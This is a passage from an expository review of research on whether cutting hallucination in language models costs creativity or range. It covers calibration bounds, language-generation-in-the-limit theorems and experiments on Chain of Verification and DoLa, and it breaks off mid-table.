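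The 20% figure comes from Kalai and colleagues, who write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about people's lunches are one-offs, in which case a calibrated model would be wrong in about half of its statements about lunch. They also show that the bound can't be improved much in general, because a model that repeats training facts most of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random, can be almost perfectly calibrated without its hallucination rate exceeding the monofact rate.

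Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the monofact rate.

The bound does not explain every fabrication. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, because authors list them on their websites and other people cite them. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, which a different design or a database could fix.

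Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar assumptions. They count a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They prove that if at most K statements are true and U are unseen, the chance that an innovating model also gives some probability to falsehoods is at least 1 − K/U. With 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, that chance is at least 99.9%. The bound holds whether or not the model is calibrated. Nearly all the unseen statements are false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them will include falsehoods, and a model that concentrates on one has no basis for choosing a true one.

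This is close to a mathematical version of the view that the two are inseparable, but it assumes that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, because anyone who has learned to add can tell that 48,317 + 26,945 is 75,262 and not 75,263, even if neither statement was in the examples they learned from. Das and Srivastava describe hallucination as a result of innovating without feedback about meaning, and they suggest that such feedback may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

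Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment that relaxed the assumption. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each output could pass as a review. The share of outputs that failed rose closely with the share that were new. But models this simple can hardly generalise at all, so most of the new text they produce will be garbled. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether modern language models show the same pattern.

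### Producing text and checking it

Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier bound in 2025 by connecting it to an ordinary sorting problem, which they call Is-It-Valid. A sorter sees a statement and has to label it either valid or an error. They prove that if a base model's probabilities don't separate valid statements from errors, the model will also produce errors when it writes. Their Corollary 1 is:

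err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the probability that the base model's output is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of mistakes on the sorting test. Half the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The model counts as labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.
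- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above that threshold and the total frequency of those statements in the source.

For 1,000 people whose birthdays come up equally often, there are 1,000 valid statements of the form "this person was born on that date" and 364,000 errors, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The ratio of valid statements to errors, |V|/|E|, is therefore 1/364, or about 0.27%, and the threshold is 1/364,000.

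Suppose the training data gives the birthdays of 800 of these people and contains nothing about the other 200. A well-trained base model gives each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it divides 1/1,000 equally among 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold. On the sorting test, the model correctly classifies the 800 known birthdays and every error, but it rejects the 200 unknown true birthdays. Those make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The statements above the threshold have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the source, so δ is zero. By the corollary, at least 20% − 0.27%, or 19.7%, of the model's output is false. The actual figure is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

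The table compares this model with two others.

| Base model | err_iiv | δ | Errors must be at least | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned no birthdays and spreads its guesses evenly | 50% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Has learned 800 and guesses the rest | 10% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Has learned 800 and only ever recites those | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

To prove the corollary, note that 2 × err_iiv is the frequency of the valid statements that the model rejects plus the fraction of the errors that it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so that fraction is at most the probability that the model produces an accepted error. The frequency of the rejected valid statements differs by at most δ from the total probability that the model assigns to everything it rejects. That total includes the rejected errors and the rejected valid statements. The valid statements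 contribute at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the corollary rearranged.

Pretraining doesn't produce the third model in the table, which makes no errors, because it minimises the average of −log p(x) over real text. A model that gives the strangers' birthdays a probability of zero has an infinite loss if one of them appears in that text. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling of this kind would lower the loss, so successful training pushes δ towards zero.

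For birthdays, this improves on the 2024 result. The older formula subtracts 300/364, or 82%, from the monofact rate, so it gives no useful minimum error rate when the monofact rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues' separate theorem for arbitrary facts, which also covers user questions and the answer "I don't know", subtracts only 2/364 for the number of wrong dates, plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, a calibrated base model will be wrong at least 19% of the time, again with 99% probability. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%.

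### Arbitrary facts and patterned facts

By the corollary, mistakes in sorting statements lead to mistakes in writing them, so anything that makes statements hard to sort can cause hallucinations. The two main causes Kalai and colleagues discuss are arbitrary facts and poor models.

If a model lacks an arbitrary fact, more computing power or a cleverer design won't help, because only a source that contains the fact can supply the missing information.

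A poor model is one that has not captured, or cannot represent, a usable pattern in its training data. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 7. These models receive the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out, checked each letter and counted correctly. Assuming that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, R1 was the better model for this task.

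Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, show the same fault more clearly because they choose each word based only on the previous two. For example, suppose the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" are equally common. When choosing between "her" and "his", the model has only "out of" as context, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has trained on. A model with access to the whole sentence can match the pronoun to "She" or "He".

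Kalai and colleagues also mention other causes. A model can repeat errors from its training text, get an oddly worded question wrong, or face a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking strong encryption.

Neither the answer to a new sum nor a stranger's birthday is in the training data, but only the sum can be worked out from it. Many examples of addition are consistent with one simple rule, and that rule gives 75,262 as the answer. No such rule exists for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala call facts that follow from a rule "systematic", and they see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. A model may still do so if it has learned the rule badly. The wrong answer is still a hallucination in the usual sense, though Kalai and Vempala note that people often class it as an arithmetic or reasoning error.

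An answer is sound if the evidence, together with the rules the model has learned from it, favours that answer over the alternatives. Whether the answer is new matters little. Kalai and Vempala ask what distinguishes inventing a book title from writing an inequality such as 17 < 124,398, if nobody has written either before. People know that they can make up true inequalities but not the titles of existing books. A model needs to be able to make the same distinction among its own answers. Kalai and Vempala think today's models may be able to represent it, because other researchers have found signs inside models of whether a statement they produce is false.

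Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that can go beyond its stored data without fabricating, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and any properly written calculation. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never fabricates anything. But it can add two numbers that nobody has added before, so it generalises without limit in one narrow field.

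This example disproves the claim that a system can't go beyond its stored facts without hallucinating. Das and Srivastava's theorem doesn't cover arithmetic because every new statement the calculator produces is true. But the example doesn't show that a useful general assistant can be equally reliable, because a programmer gave the calculator its rule, whereas a language model has to learn its rules from examples and judge when they apply. The system also can't write a story or suggest a hypothesis. Most of what people want from a model is less determined by rules than a sum, but easier to infer than a stranger's birthday.

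### When the evidence makes an answer probable

Marta Lindqvist is a retired piano tuner with a Swedish surname. A model could reasonably infer from this that she is probably Swedish and probably over sixty. Neither inference is certain or stated in the training data, but both have support. If the model instead says that she was born in Uppsala in 1951, it has fabricated the town and the year, because the evidence supports only a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that students who bluff in exams tend to write "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

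Whether an inference becomes a fabrication also depends on how the model words it. Suppose a model is 80% sure of the nationality of each of 100 people, and its confidence is accurate. If it states all 100 nationalities as fact, about 20 of its statements will be false. If it writes "probably" each time, it makes the same inferences but accurately conveys how far to trust them.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their original theory barely covers this middle ground. In their example about lunches, some people are "predictable eaters" who have the same meal in the same place every day, and a model that learns those habits can hallucinate less. A looser version of their bound allows some unseen factoids to be more likely than the average, up to a fixed ratio, but the bound weakens as the ratio grows and eventually guarantees nothing.

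*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds to the theory a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. These lie between the statements that the data settles and the arbitrary ones. Each candidate has some probability of being true, given the training data. If the candidates that a model produces have an average probability of γ, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is γ/(1 − γ). On average, the model makes nine discoveries for every falsehood when γ is 0.9, but only one for every nine falsehoods when γ is 0.1. A developer can choose safer or bolder candidates, but no training method can achieve a better ratio than the evidence permits.

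Their theory also reverses the usual view of monofacts. When the monofact rate is high, much of the field is still unseen, so new statements make up more of a calibrated model's output, and some of them are true. If the other error terms are negligible, the share of output that consists of discoveries is at most the monofact rate multiplied by the highest probability that any candidate on the frontier is true. With a monofact rate of 20% and candidates that are at most 50% likely to be true, the limit is 10%.

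Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In one task, the model had to give a material's formula from a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a partial description of a crystal. The test materials first appeared in a public database after the cutoff dates for both the models' knowledge and the researchers' training data. The researchers built training sets of equal size, varying the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once from 0% to 100%. In the other task, the model had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

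In both tasks, the models found more of the right answers as the monofact rate rose. The trend held when the researchers kept the variety of the materials constant, so variety alone doesn't explain it. When they tested one model on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, wrong formulas increased along with right ones, as the theory predicts. Training on the same examples three or five times instead of once made the model less calibrated at high monofact rates, and the benefit of monofacts disappeared.

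These results are good evidence that new truths and new errors can come from the same part of a model's output, but they do not show that a model has to assert the errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues count every wrong formula as a hallucination, but a model that offers a formula as a candidate for a laboratory to test is not asserting that it is correct. They also accept only the recorded answer, so a different material that met the requirements would count as a failure. The trade-off also does not cover deduction. Their theory treats anything that the data already settles as "obvious", which would include a theorem that follows from known axioms, even if nobody had proved it in fifty years.

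### Which models the bounds cover

The bounds that use the monofact rate or δ apply fully only to a model that is calibrated to its training text, as base models tend to be. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and Kalai and Vempala caution against reading their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Both papers reproduce charts from OpenAI's work on GPT-4 showing that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much worse after post-training. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that each stage of post-training makes calibration worse, and that larger models are no better calibrated than small ones. The chatbots that people use have all had post-training, so the bounds apply much less to them.

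A less calibrated model may hallucinate less, but it doesn't always. Miao and Kearns deliberately made their simulated models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate. But *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single record, introduced miscalibration that led to more hallucination. Miscalibration removes errors when it moves probability from unseen statements to well-attested ones, and adds them when it moves probability the other way.

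The bounds do not constrain models that always abstain or only recite correct text, because these models are badly miscalibrated. Theorems about language generation in the limit do not rely on calibration, and they address whether a model that avoids errors must always give up some of its range.

For arbitrary facts, the calibration a model must give up to stop hallucinating is of little use to users. A base model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if strangers' birthdays appear in its output about as often as they do in obituaries and public records. A user asking a chatbot for a birthday doesn't need that. A model that has learned 800 of 1,000 people's birthdays, and answers "I don't know" for the rest, fails this standard, but its confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly. It also keeps its ability to add numbers it hasn't seen before and to infer from her name that Marta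 Lindqvist is probably Swedish.

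## Do theorems show that a model must give up range to avoid errors?

A model that only recites correct text makes no errors but gives up nearly all its range. Since 2024, computer scientists have studied how much range an error-free generator must give up by treating generation as a game between two players. This approach requires no assumptions about calibration or the generator's internal workings. Some of the resulting theorems appear to prove that range requires hallucination and others that it doesn't, but they differ mainly in their definitions of range.

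### The game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the game in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences, all working programs or all multiples of 6. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string, and it is never told whether that string was right. It succeeds if, from some step onwards, every output is a string in the hidden language that the adversary hasn't yet revealed.

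In this research, a hallucination is any output outside the hidden language. Breadth is the share of valid outputs that the generator eventually produces, and mode collapse occurs when its range shrinks to a small part of those outputs.

Suppose each candidate language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the hidden number is 6. The adversary first reveals 24. The hidden number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24, and in every case the multiples of 24 belong to the language. A generator that outputs only 48, 72, 96 and so on will never make an error, but it will produce only a quarter of the multiples of 6. Another generator might guess that the hidden number is 4 and output 28, which is an error.

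If the adversary reveals 18 next, the hidden number must divide both 24 and 18, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6. Every multiple of 6 is now safe, so the cautious generator can start producing all of them, although it still can't tell which of the four numbers the adversary picked. In this family of languages, caution reduces the generator's breadth only temporarily.

In other families, no unseen string is ever certain to belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of languages made of an endless, evenly spaced sequence, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, plus any finite set of extra numbers. However many numbers the generator has seen, all of them could be extras. It can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest numbers so far to the largest, so that after 20 and 26 it outputs 32. Once the adversary has used up the extras, the two largest numbers will soon both come from the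 sequence, and every output from then on will be right, although the generator has no way to determine when this has happened.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator succeeds on every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The obvious method, using the first language on the list that fits the strings revealed so far, can get stuck on a language that is too large. If the true language is "multiples of 6" but "multiples of 3" comes before it on the list, everything the adversary reveals will fit "multiples of 3", and the generator may forever output wrong numbers such as 9 and 15.

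Their generator avoids this by favoring smaller languages. At step t it takes the first t candidates and drops those that don't contain all the revealed strings. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The generator outputs a string from the last critical candidate.

This works because only finitely many candidates come before the hidden language. Each either contains the whole hidden language or lacks one of its strings. If a candidate lacks a string, the adversary must eventually reveal that string, and the generator then drops the candidate. After finitely many steps, all the earlier candidates that remain contain the hidden language, so the hidden language is critical. Any critical candidate further down is contained in the hidden language, so all further outputs are valid.

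This result surprised people because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can always work out which language the adversary picked, even for fairly simple lists of possible languages. Generating from a language is easier than identifying it, but the generator cannot determine when it has reached the hidden language, so it may keep moving to smaller ones. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how narrow an error-free generator can be. If the language is all positive whole numbers, the generator could output only powers of 10. If it is English, the generator could keep repeating one sentence in praise of itself, adding another "very" each time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every generator that stops making errors must risk this kind of collapse.

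### Covering the whole language

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that a model must give up breadth to avoid errors if breadth means covering everything. In their main setting, the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution rather than ordered by an adversary. As the data grows, the generator must become able to produce every unseen string in the language and nothing outside it. They proved that this is impossible for any list of candidate languages where the correct one cannot be identified from examples, and most lists of interest are of this kind.

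The proof shows that a perfect generator would make it possible to identify the hidden language. Its possible outputs would match that language exactly, so someone could identify it by comparing the candidates with those outputs. But Kalavasis and colleagues extended Gold's negative result to random examples, so no such method can exist. Their proof assumes that a program can check whether the generator could ever output a given string. They show that such a program exists for any generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a collection of languages on which every generator fails, without making that assumption.

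Kalavasis and colleagues conclude informally that a model with breadth "must hallucinate". But their standard of breadth is very high. A generator that could produce all but one in every million valid strings would fail it, as would one that only outputs "I am a language model". They also consider a weaker standard that lets a generator miss any finite number of valid strings. Generators that eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs can't meet that standard either.

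Full breadth without errors is possible for every countable list if the generator also sees strings from outside the language, labelled as invalid. If the language is the multiples of 6, valid examples can never rule out "multiples of 3", because every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3. Learning that 9 is invalid rules it out at once. With both kinds of example, the obvious method of working through the list no longer gets stuck.

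Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback on bad answers during post-training can reduce hallucination without causing mode collapse. The theorem supports this in principle, but it assumes an endless supply of labelled examples that eventually rules out every wrong candidate. How much a limited number of examples helps depends on the subject. One invalid example can correct a wrong rule about multiples, but learning that Marta Lindqvist was not born on 3 May still leaves 364 other possible dates.

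### Covering half of it

A generator that can't cover everything might still cover a lot. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure how much by listing the strings of the hidden language in a fixed order, for example by importance, and taking the share of the first n that the generator ever outputs. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share, which is roughly the level that it keeps returning to at its lowest as n grows:

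lower density = lim inf (n → ∞) of (number of the first n strings that the generator outputs) ÷ n

A generator that outputs every multiple of 24 has a density of one quarter in the multiples of 6. The powers of 10 have density zero in the whole numbers, since there are only seven of them up to a million. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original generator also has density zero on some lists. Kleinberg and Wei found a different generator that stops making errors after finitely many steps and always has a density of at least one eighth. Later in 2025, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, they raised this to one half and proved that no deterministic generator can guarantee more.

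The limit of one half comes from taking turns, not from avoiding errors. Even a generator that knows the hidden language faces this limit, because the adversary can always reveal the most important string that neither player has used, and the generator gets no credit for repeating it. The players therefore split the strings about equally. If the generator could output nine strings for each one the adversary revealed, the limit would be nine tenths. Cai and colleagues show that a randomized generator can guarantee 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary has to fix its order in advance.

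Cai and colleagues also found a simpler method that reaches one half, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified a version of their proof. They slow down Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator so that it looks further down the list only after its current guess has survived for a waiting time that grows exponentially. When the adversary reveals a string outside the current guess, the generator can no longer output that string, but by then it has output many strings that come earlier in the order. Among the first n strings, it misses only about log n in this way, a negligible share.

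The guarantee still holds when the data is incomplete. If the adversary reveals only a part of the language with density α, the generator can still reach a density of α/2. For example, if the adversary reveals 40% of the strings, the generator can cover at least 20% of the language.

These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, which is about generators that must be able to produce every string in the language. Kleinberg and Wei also count everything the generator outputs over an endless run, during which it keeps learning, while Kalavasis and colleagues consider what it could output after a given amount of training. The second approach is closer to a real model, which developers train and then release. Kleinberg and Wei's first paper also has a result about single moments. If the generator must also name the candidate language it is using at each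 step, then on some lists the set of strings it chooses from must become extremely sparse again and again, although it can be broad in between.

A generator might also cover half of a language overall and still leave out a whole topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei's *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) places each string at a point in space, as language models do when they represent text by lists of numbers, and requires good coverage of every region that contains enough strings. By this stricter measure, one half is no longer always possible. For any value from zero to one half, there is a list containing a language for which an eventually error-free generator can guarantee that value and no more. In spaces with two or more dimensions, the generator that does best for one possible language may have to do worse for another. But in those spaces coverage can fall to zero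 even when the generator knows the language, so avoiding errors doesn't explain all of the loss.

### Covering it in time

In Kleinberg and Wei's game, a generator gets the same credit for outputting an important string after a million steps or after a trillion. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) add deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. The strings are ranked by preference, such as from simpler to more complex, and the i-th string of the hidden language counts only if the generator outputs it by step D(i). They proved that there are lists on which every generator that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero, however generous the deadlines are.

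Their proof uses languages nested inside one another. In one example, the largest language is all the positive whole numbers. These numbers fall into blocks, each twice as long as the one before: 1, then 2–3, then 4–7, then 8–15 and so on. Language 1 contains the first two blocks in full but only the first number of each later block, so it is 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. Language 2 follows the same pattern but contains the first three blocks in full, language 3 the first four, and so on. Together these languages contain every number, but each is very sparse. Language 3 contains only 31 of the first million numbers.

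The adversary picks the language of all the numbers but at first reveals only numbers from language 1, as if it had picked that. An error-free generator must eventually stop outputting anything else, because language 1 might be the real one. The adversary waits until the generator has stopped and so many deadlines have passed that the generator has output hardly any of the strings that were due. The adversary then reveals 5, behaves as if it had picked language 2, and waits even longer. It repeats this with every language in turn, so it eventually reveals every number, but there are infinitely many moments when the share of strings the generator has output on time is close to zero. Longer deadlines don't help, because the adversary can always wait longer. Without deadlines, the generator could catch up each time the adversary moved on.

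A generator can solve this problem if it is allowed a few errors. Ganju and colleagues designed one that usually follows Kleinberg and Wei's method but occasionally picks a candidate at random from a growing part of the list and outputs that candidate's first unused string. While the adversary behaves as if it had picked language 1, some of these guesses come from the language of all numbers and eventually produce 5, 6 and 7. If language 1 were the real one, those outputs would be errors. The generator guesses less and less often, so its error rate approaches zero, though it may never stop making errors.

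The table shows the density a generator can guarantee on every countable list. "Superlinear" deadlines, such as i², grow faster than any fixed multiple of i, while "linear" ones, such as 100 × i, grow in proportion to i.

| Errors the generator may make | No deadlines | Superlinear deadlines | Linear deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infinitely many, at a rate that approaches zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

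The number of errors has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of deadlines that have passed. If D(i) = i², then 1,000 deadlines have passed by step 1,000,000, so errors on the order of 1,000, or 0.1% of the outputs, would be enough. By step one trillion, the error rate needed falls to about 0.0001%. With linear deadlines, the number of strings due grows in proportion to the number of steps, so guesses would have to make up a fixed share of the output and the error rate couldn't approach zero.

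Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination is "a necessary ingredient" for this kind of breadth and plays a fundamental role in exploration. Their theorem is the best mathematical support for the view that a generator needs errors to have range. But their generator needs only to try out strings that may be invalid, and the game counts every such trial as a hallucination because the generator cannot mark an output as a guess. Error-free generators also fail only intermittently. Ganju and colleagues show that one of them cannot sustain a timely share of about one half but can reach it at infinitely many moments, even when the i-th string is due at step i.

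### Languages that require errors

Without deadlines, every countable list has a generator that makes only finitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found that for some collections too large to put on a numbered list, every generator must keep making errors forever.

Their simplest example is like a road that forks after every town. The first town has one house, the second has two, and so on. Each language consists of all the houses along one endless route. When the adversary reveals a house, the generator knows that the route passes through that town, so it can safely output the town's other houses. Once the adversary has revealed the last house in a town, the generator has to guess which fork the route takes. The adversary can always take the other one, so it can force one error per town. The first 100 towns have 5,050 houses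 between them, so the generator makes about 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or 2%. After 1,000 towns the rate is about 0.2%, and it keeps falling towards zero, although the generator never stops making errors.

Panigrahi and colleagues changed the sizes of the towns and the number of forks to build, for every error rate above zero, a collection on which no generator can do better than that rate. The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, where the generator may never output a valid string because the adversary can always reveal a number larger than any either player has used.

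Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth, and no general rule sets how much breadth a given error rate allows. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection on which a generator can stop making errors but can guarantee only a density of zero, and no error rate improves that guarantee. They also show that for any error rate above zero and any density up to one half, some collection has exactly that minimum error rate and that maximum density.

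These collections are unusual. Every computer program is a finite text, so all the languages that programs can define fit on a single numbered list. If the road in the example could follow only routes that some program describes, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would apply, and a generator could eventually stop making errors.

### An impossibility theorem about confidence

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a model's answer as the result of an auction in which its internal components, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the text. He lists four properties of an ideal answer: the components report what they know truthfully, every relevant component contributes, the combined answer is no more confident than their knowledge justifies, and it is the best answer that this knowledge allows. He proves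 that when the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their reports can have all four properties. The proof adapts the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which shows that if a scheme uses payments to get people to report their preferences honestly and then chooses the best outcome, the payments generally can't balance.

In Karpowicz's example, a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but none about the result. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%. It could respond that it has no information about the talks, which would withhold what it has. Or it could respond that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last answer unsatisfying.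 But the answer contains no falsehood, so by the usual definition the model has avoided hallucination, and it has given up only a guess about the result.

Karpowicz himself defines hallucination differently, as an answer that is more confident than the model's components justify, whether or not it is true. For instance, suppose two components would each give an answer a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds up their contributions, which multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Karpowicz counts the extra confidence as unjustified. But if the two components relied on independent evidence, and the answer had a 50% probability before that evidence, 94% would be right.

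Karpowicz writes that the theorem does not prove that an output must be factually incorrect, or that every model or query must fail. The amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into components, and the conflict can disappear when his conditions don't hold. He also proves that meaningful reasoning is incompatible with a strict ban on adding information, and concludes that such a ban is the wrong way to make models safe. He treats creative output as a deliberate extension of what a model may say beyond its evidence, "not as proof that all creativity is factual error".

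### What carries over to real models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game leaves out much of what matters for a chatbot. Its guarantees hold only in the limit. A generator guaranteed to stop making errors eventually might need more steps than any computer could run, and there is no way to tell when it has made its last error. Density is also defined in the limit, so changing the first trillion strings doesn't affect it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is enough for a finite list of candidates, but for infinite lists there is no such number in general. The theorems therefore can't predict how much variety a particular model will lose when its developers reduce its errors, so that has to be measured.

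Several of the results also depend on an adversary who arranges the examples as unhelpfully as possible. In Ganju and colleagues' proof, the adversary withholds most of the language until the generator has been misled. Training text has gaps and biases, but nobody arranges it in response to what the model writes. This objection doesn't apply to Kalavasis and colleagues' main theorem, which uses random examples, or to Kalai and Vempala's bound on calibrated models.

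The generator in these games has to output a string at every step, even when it has no basis for choosing one. In the example of the forking road, it makes errors only when it has run out of houses that are certain to be on the route. If it could abstain at those steps, it would make no errors and would still output every house that it had good reason to output. Abstaining wouldn't help with deadlines, because a generator that outputs nothing still misses them. To meet them, it would need to be able to offer a string as a guess, and users would have to accept guesses as useful.

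Finally, the hidden language can stand for different things, so a valid sentence doesn't have to be true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest thinking of the language as all grammatical sentences. "Marta Lindqvist was born on 14 March" is then valid regardless of when she was born, and a generator could invent citations forever without making an error in the game.

Kalavasis and colleagues instead treat the hidden language as the facts of the world and everything outside it as false. Full breadth then means being able to state every truth missing from the training data, including every stranger's birthday. A model without that ability lacks knowledge, which is different from lacking imagination. On this reading, an error-free generator couldn't write a novel either, but only because every sentence in the game counts as an assertion.

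The hidden language could also be all the good stories about lighthouse keepers. An error is then a bad story, and the theorems imply that a generator that learns only from good examples may have to write some bad stories or miss some good ones. This limits creative range, but it has nothing to do with stating falsehoods as fact. To show that eliminating hallucination would eliminate creativity, a theorem would have to prove that a model that avoids false assertions can write fewer stories or propose fewer hypotheses. None of the theorems about this game proves that, because the game has only one hidden language and one kind of error.

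## What happened to creativity and reasoning when hallucination was reduced?

To find out whether hallucination and creativity can be separated, researchers need to measure both in the same model, before and after an attempt to reduce hallucination. Few experiments have measured both. Researchers who measured creativity have sometimes assumed that hallucination fell without measuring it. Those who measured hallucination have mostly tested reasoning and programming, where answers are easy to grade, rather than fiction.

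### Three methods tried on programs and stories

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) measured how three established methods for reducing hallucination each affected a model's creativity. None of the methods retrains the model. The researchers expected all three to reduce creativity.

In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them, turns the results into recommendations, and then revises the draft. If the draft gives 14 March as Marta Lindqvist's birthday, one question might be when she was born. If the model then answered 9 October, the mismatch would suggest that it doesn't know.

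Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how a language model chooses each word. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each revising the output of the one before, and normally takes its next-word probabilities from the last layer. DoLa also computes them from an earlier layer, choosing at each step the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then divides each word's final probability by its earlier probability and rescales the results, which favours words whose probability rose between the two layers.

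Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The earlier layer gives Sydney 40% and Canberra 5%, and the last layer gives them 50% and 45%. Ordinary sampling would favour Sydney. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives 1.25 for Sydney and 9 for Canberra, so Canberra gets about 88% if we ignore all other words.

The third method was retrieval. The researchers built a searchable collection of coding tutorials, documentation and programs, and added the three best-matching passages to each prompt. They used it only for programming, because there is no obvious collection to search when writing a story.

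The programming test, NeoCoder, has 199 problems from the competition site Codeforces, each with about 30 solutions by people. The model solves a problem freely, and then again as the test bans one technique after another, up to five. A second language model lists the techniques in each program. The two scores are:

convergent creativity = programs that pass every test case and use no banned technique ÷ all programs

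divergent creativity = the average, over all programs, of (techniques that no human solution uses ÷ all techniques in the program)

A program that uses five techniques, one of which appears in no human solution, gets a divergent score of 20% whether or not it works.

The story test, CS4, starts from 50 writing instructions. GPT-4 writes a basic story for each, and the model under test revises it to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 requirements. Here the scores are:

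convergent creativity = (average coherence rating ÷ 5) × (requirements met ÷ requirements given)

divergent creativity = (different word pairs ÷ all word pairs) × the same ratio for three-word sequences × the same ratio for four-word sequences

For example, "the sea was grey and the sea was cold" contains eight word pairs, six of them distinct, because "the sea" and "sea was" each occur twice. Six of its seven three-word sequences and all six of its four-word sequences are distinct, so it scores 6/8 × 6/7 × 6/6, or about 0.64.

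Banerjee and colleagues ran the programming test on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and on Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. They ran the story test only on the two smaller Llama models and Mistral. They averaged three runs of each setting. The table shows each change in divergent creativity as a percentage of the same model's score without the method, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 is +4%.

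| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder; −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for both Llama models; about +2% for Mistral |
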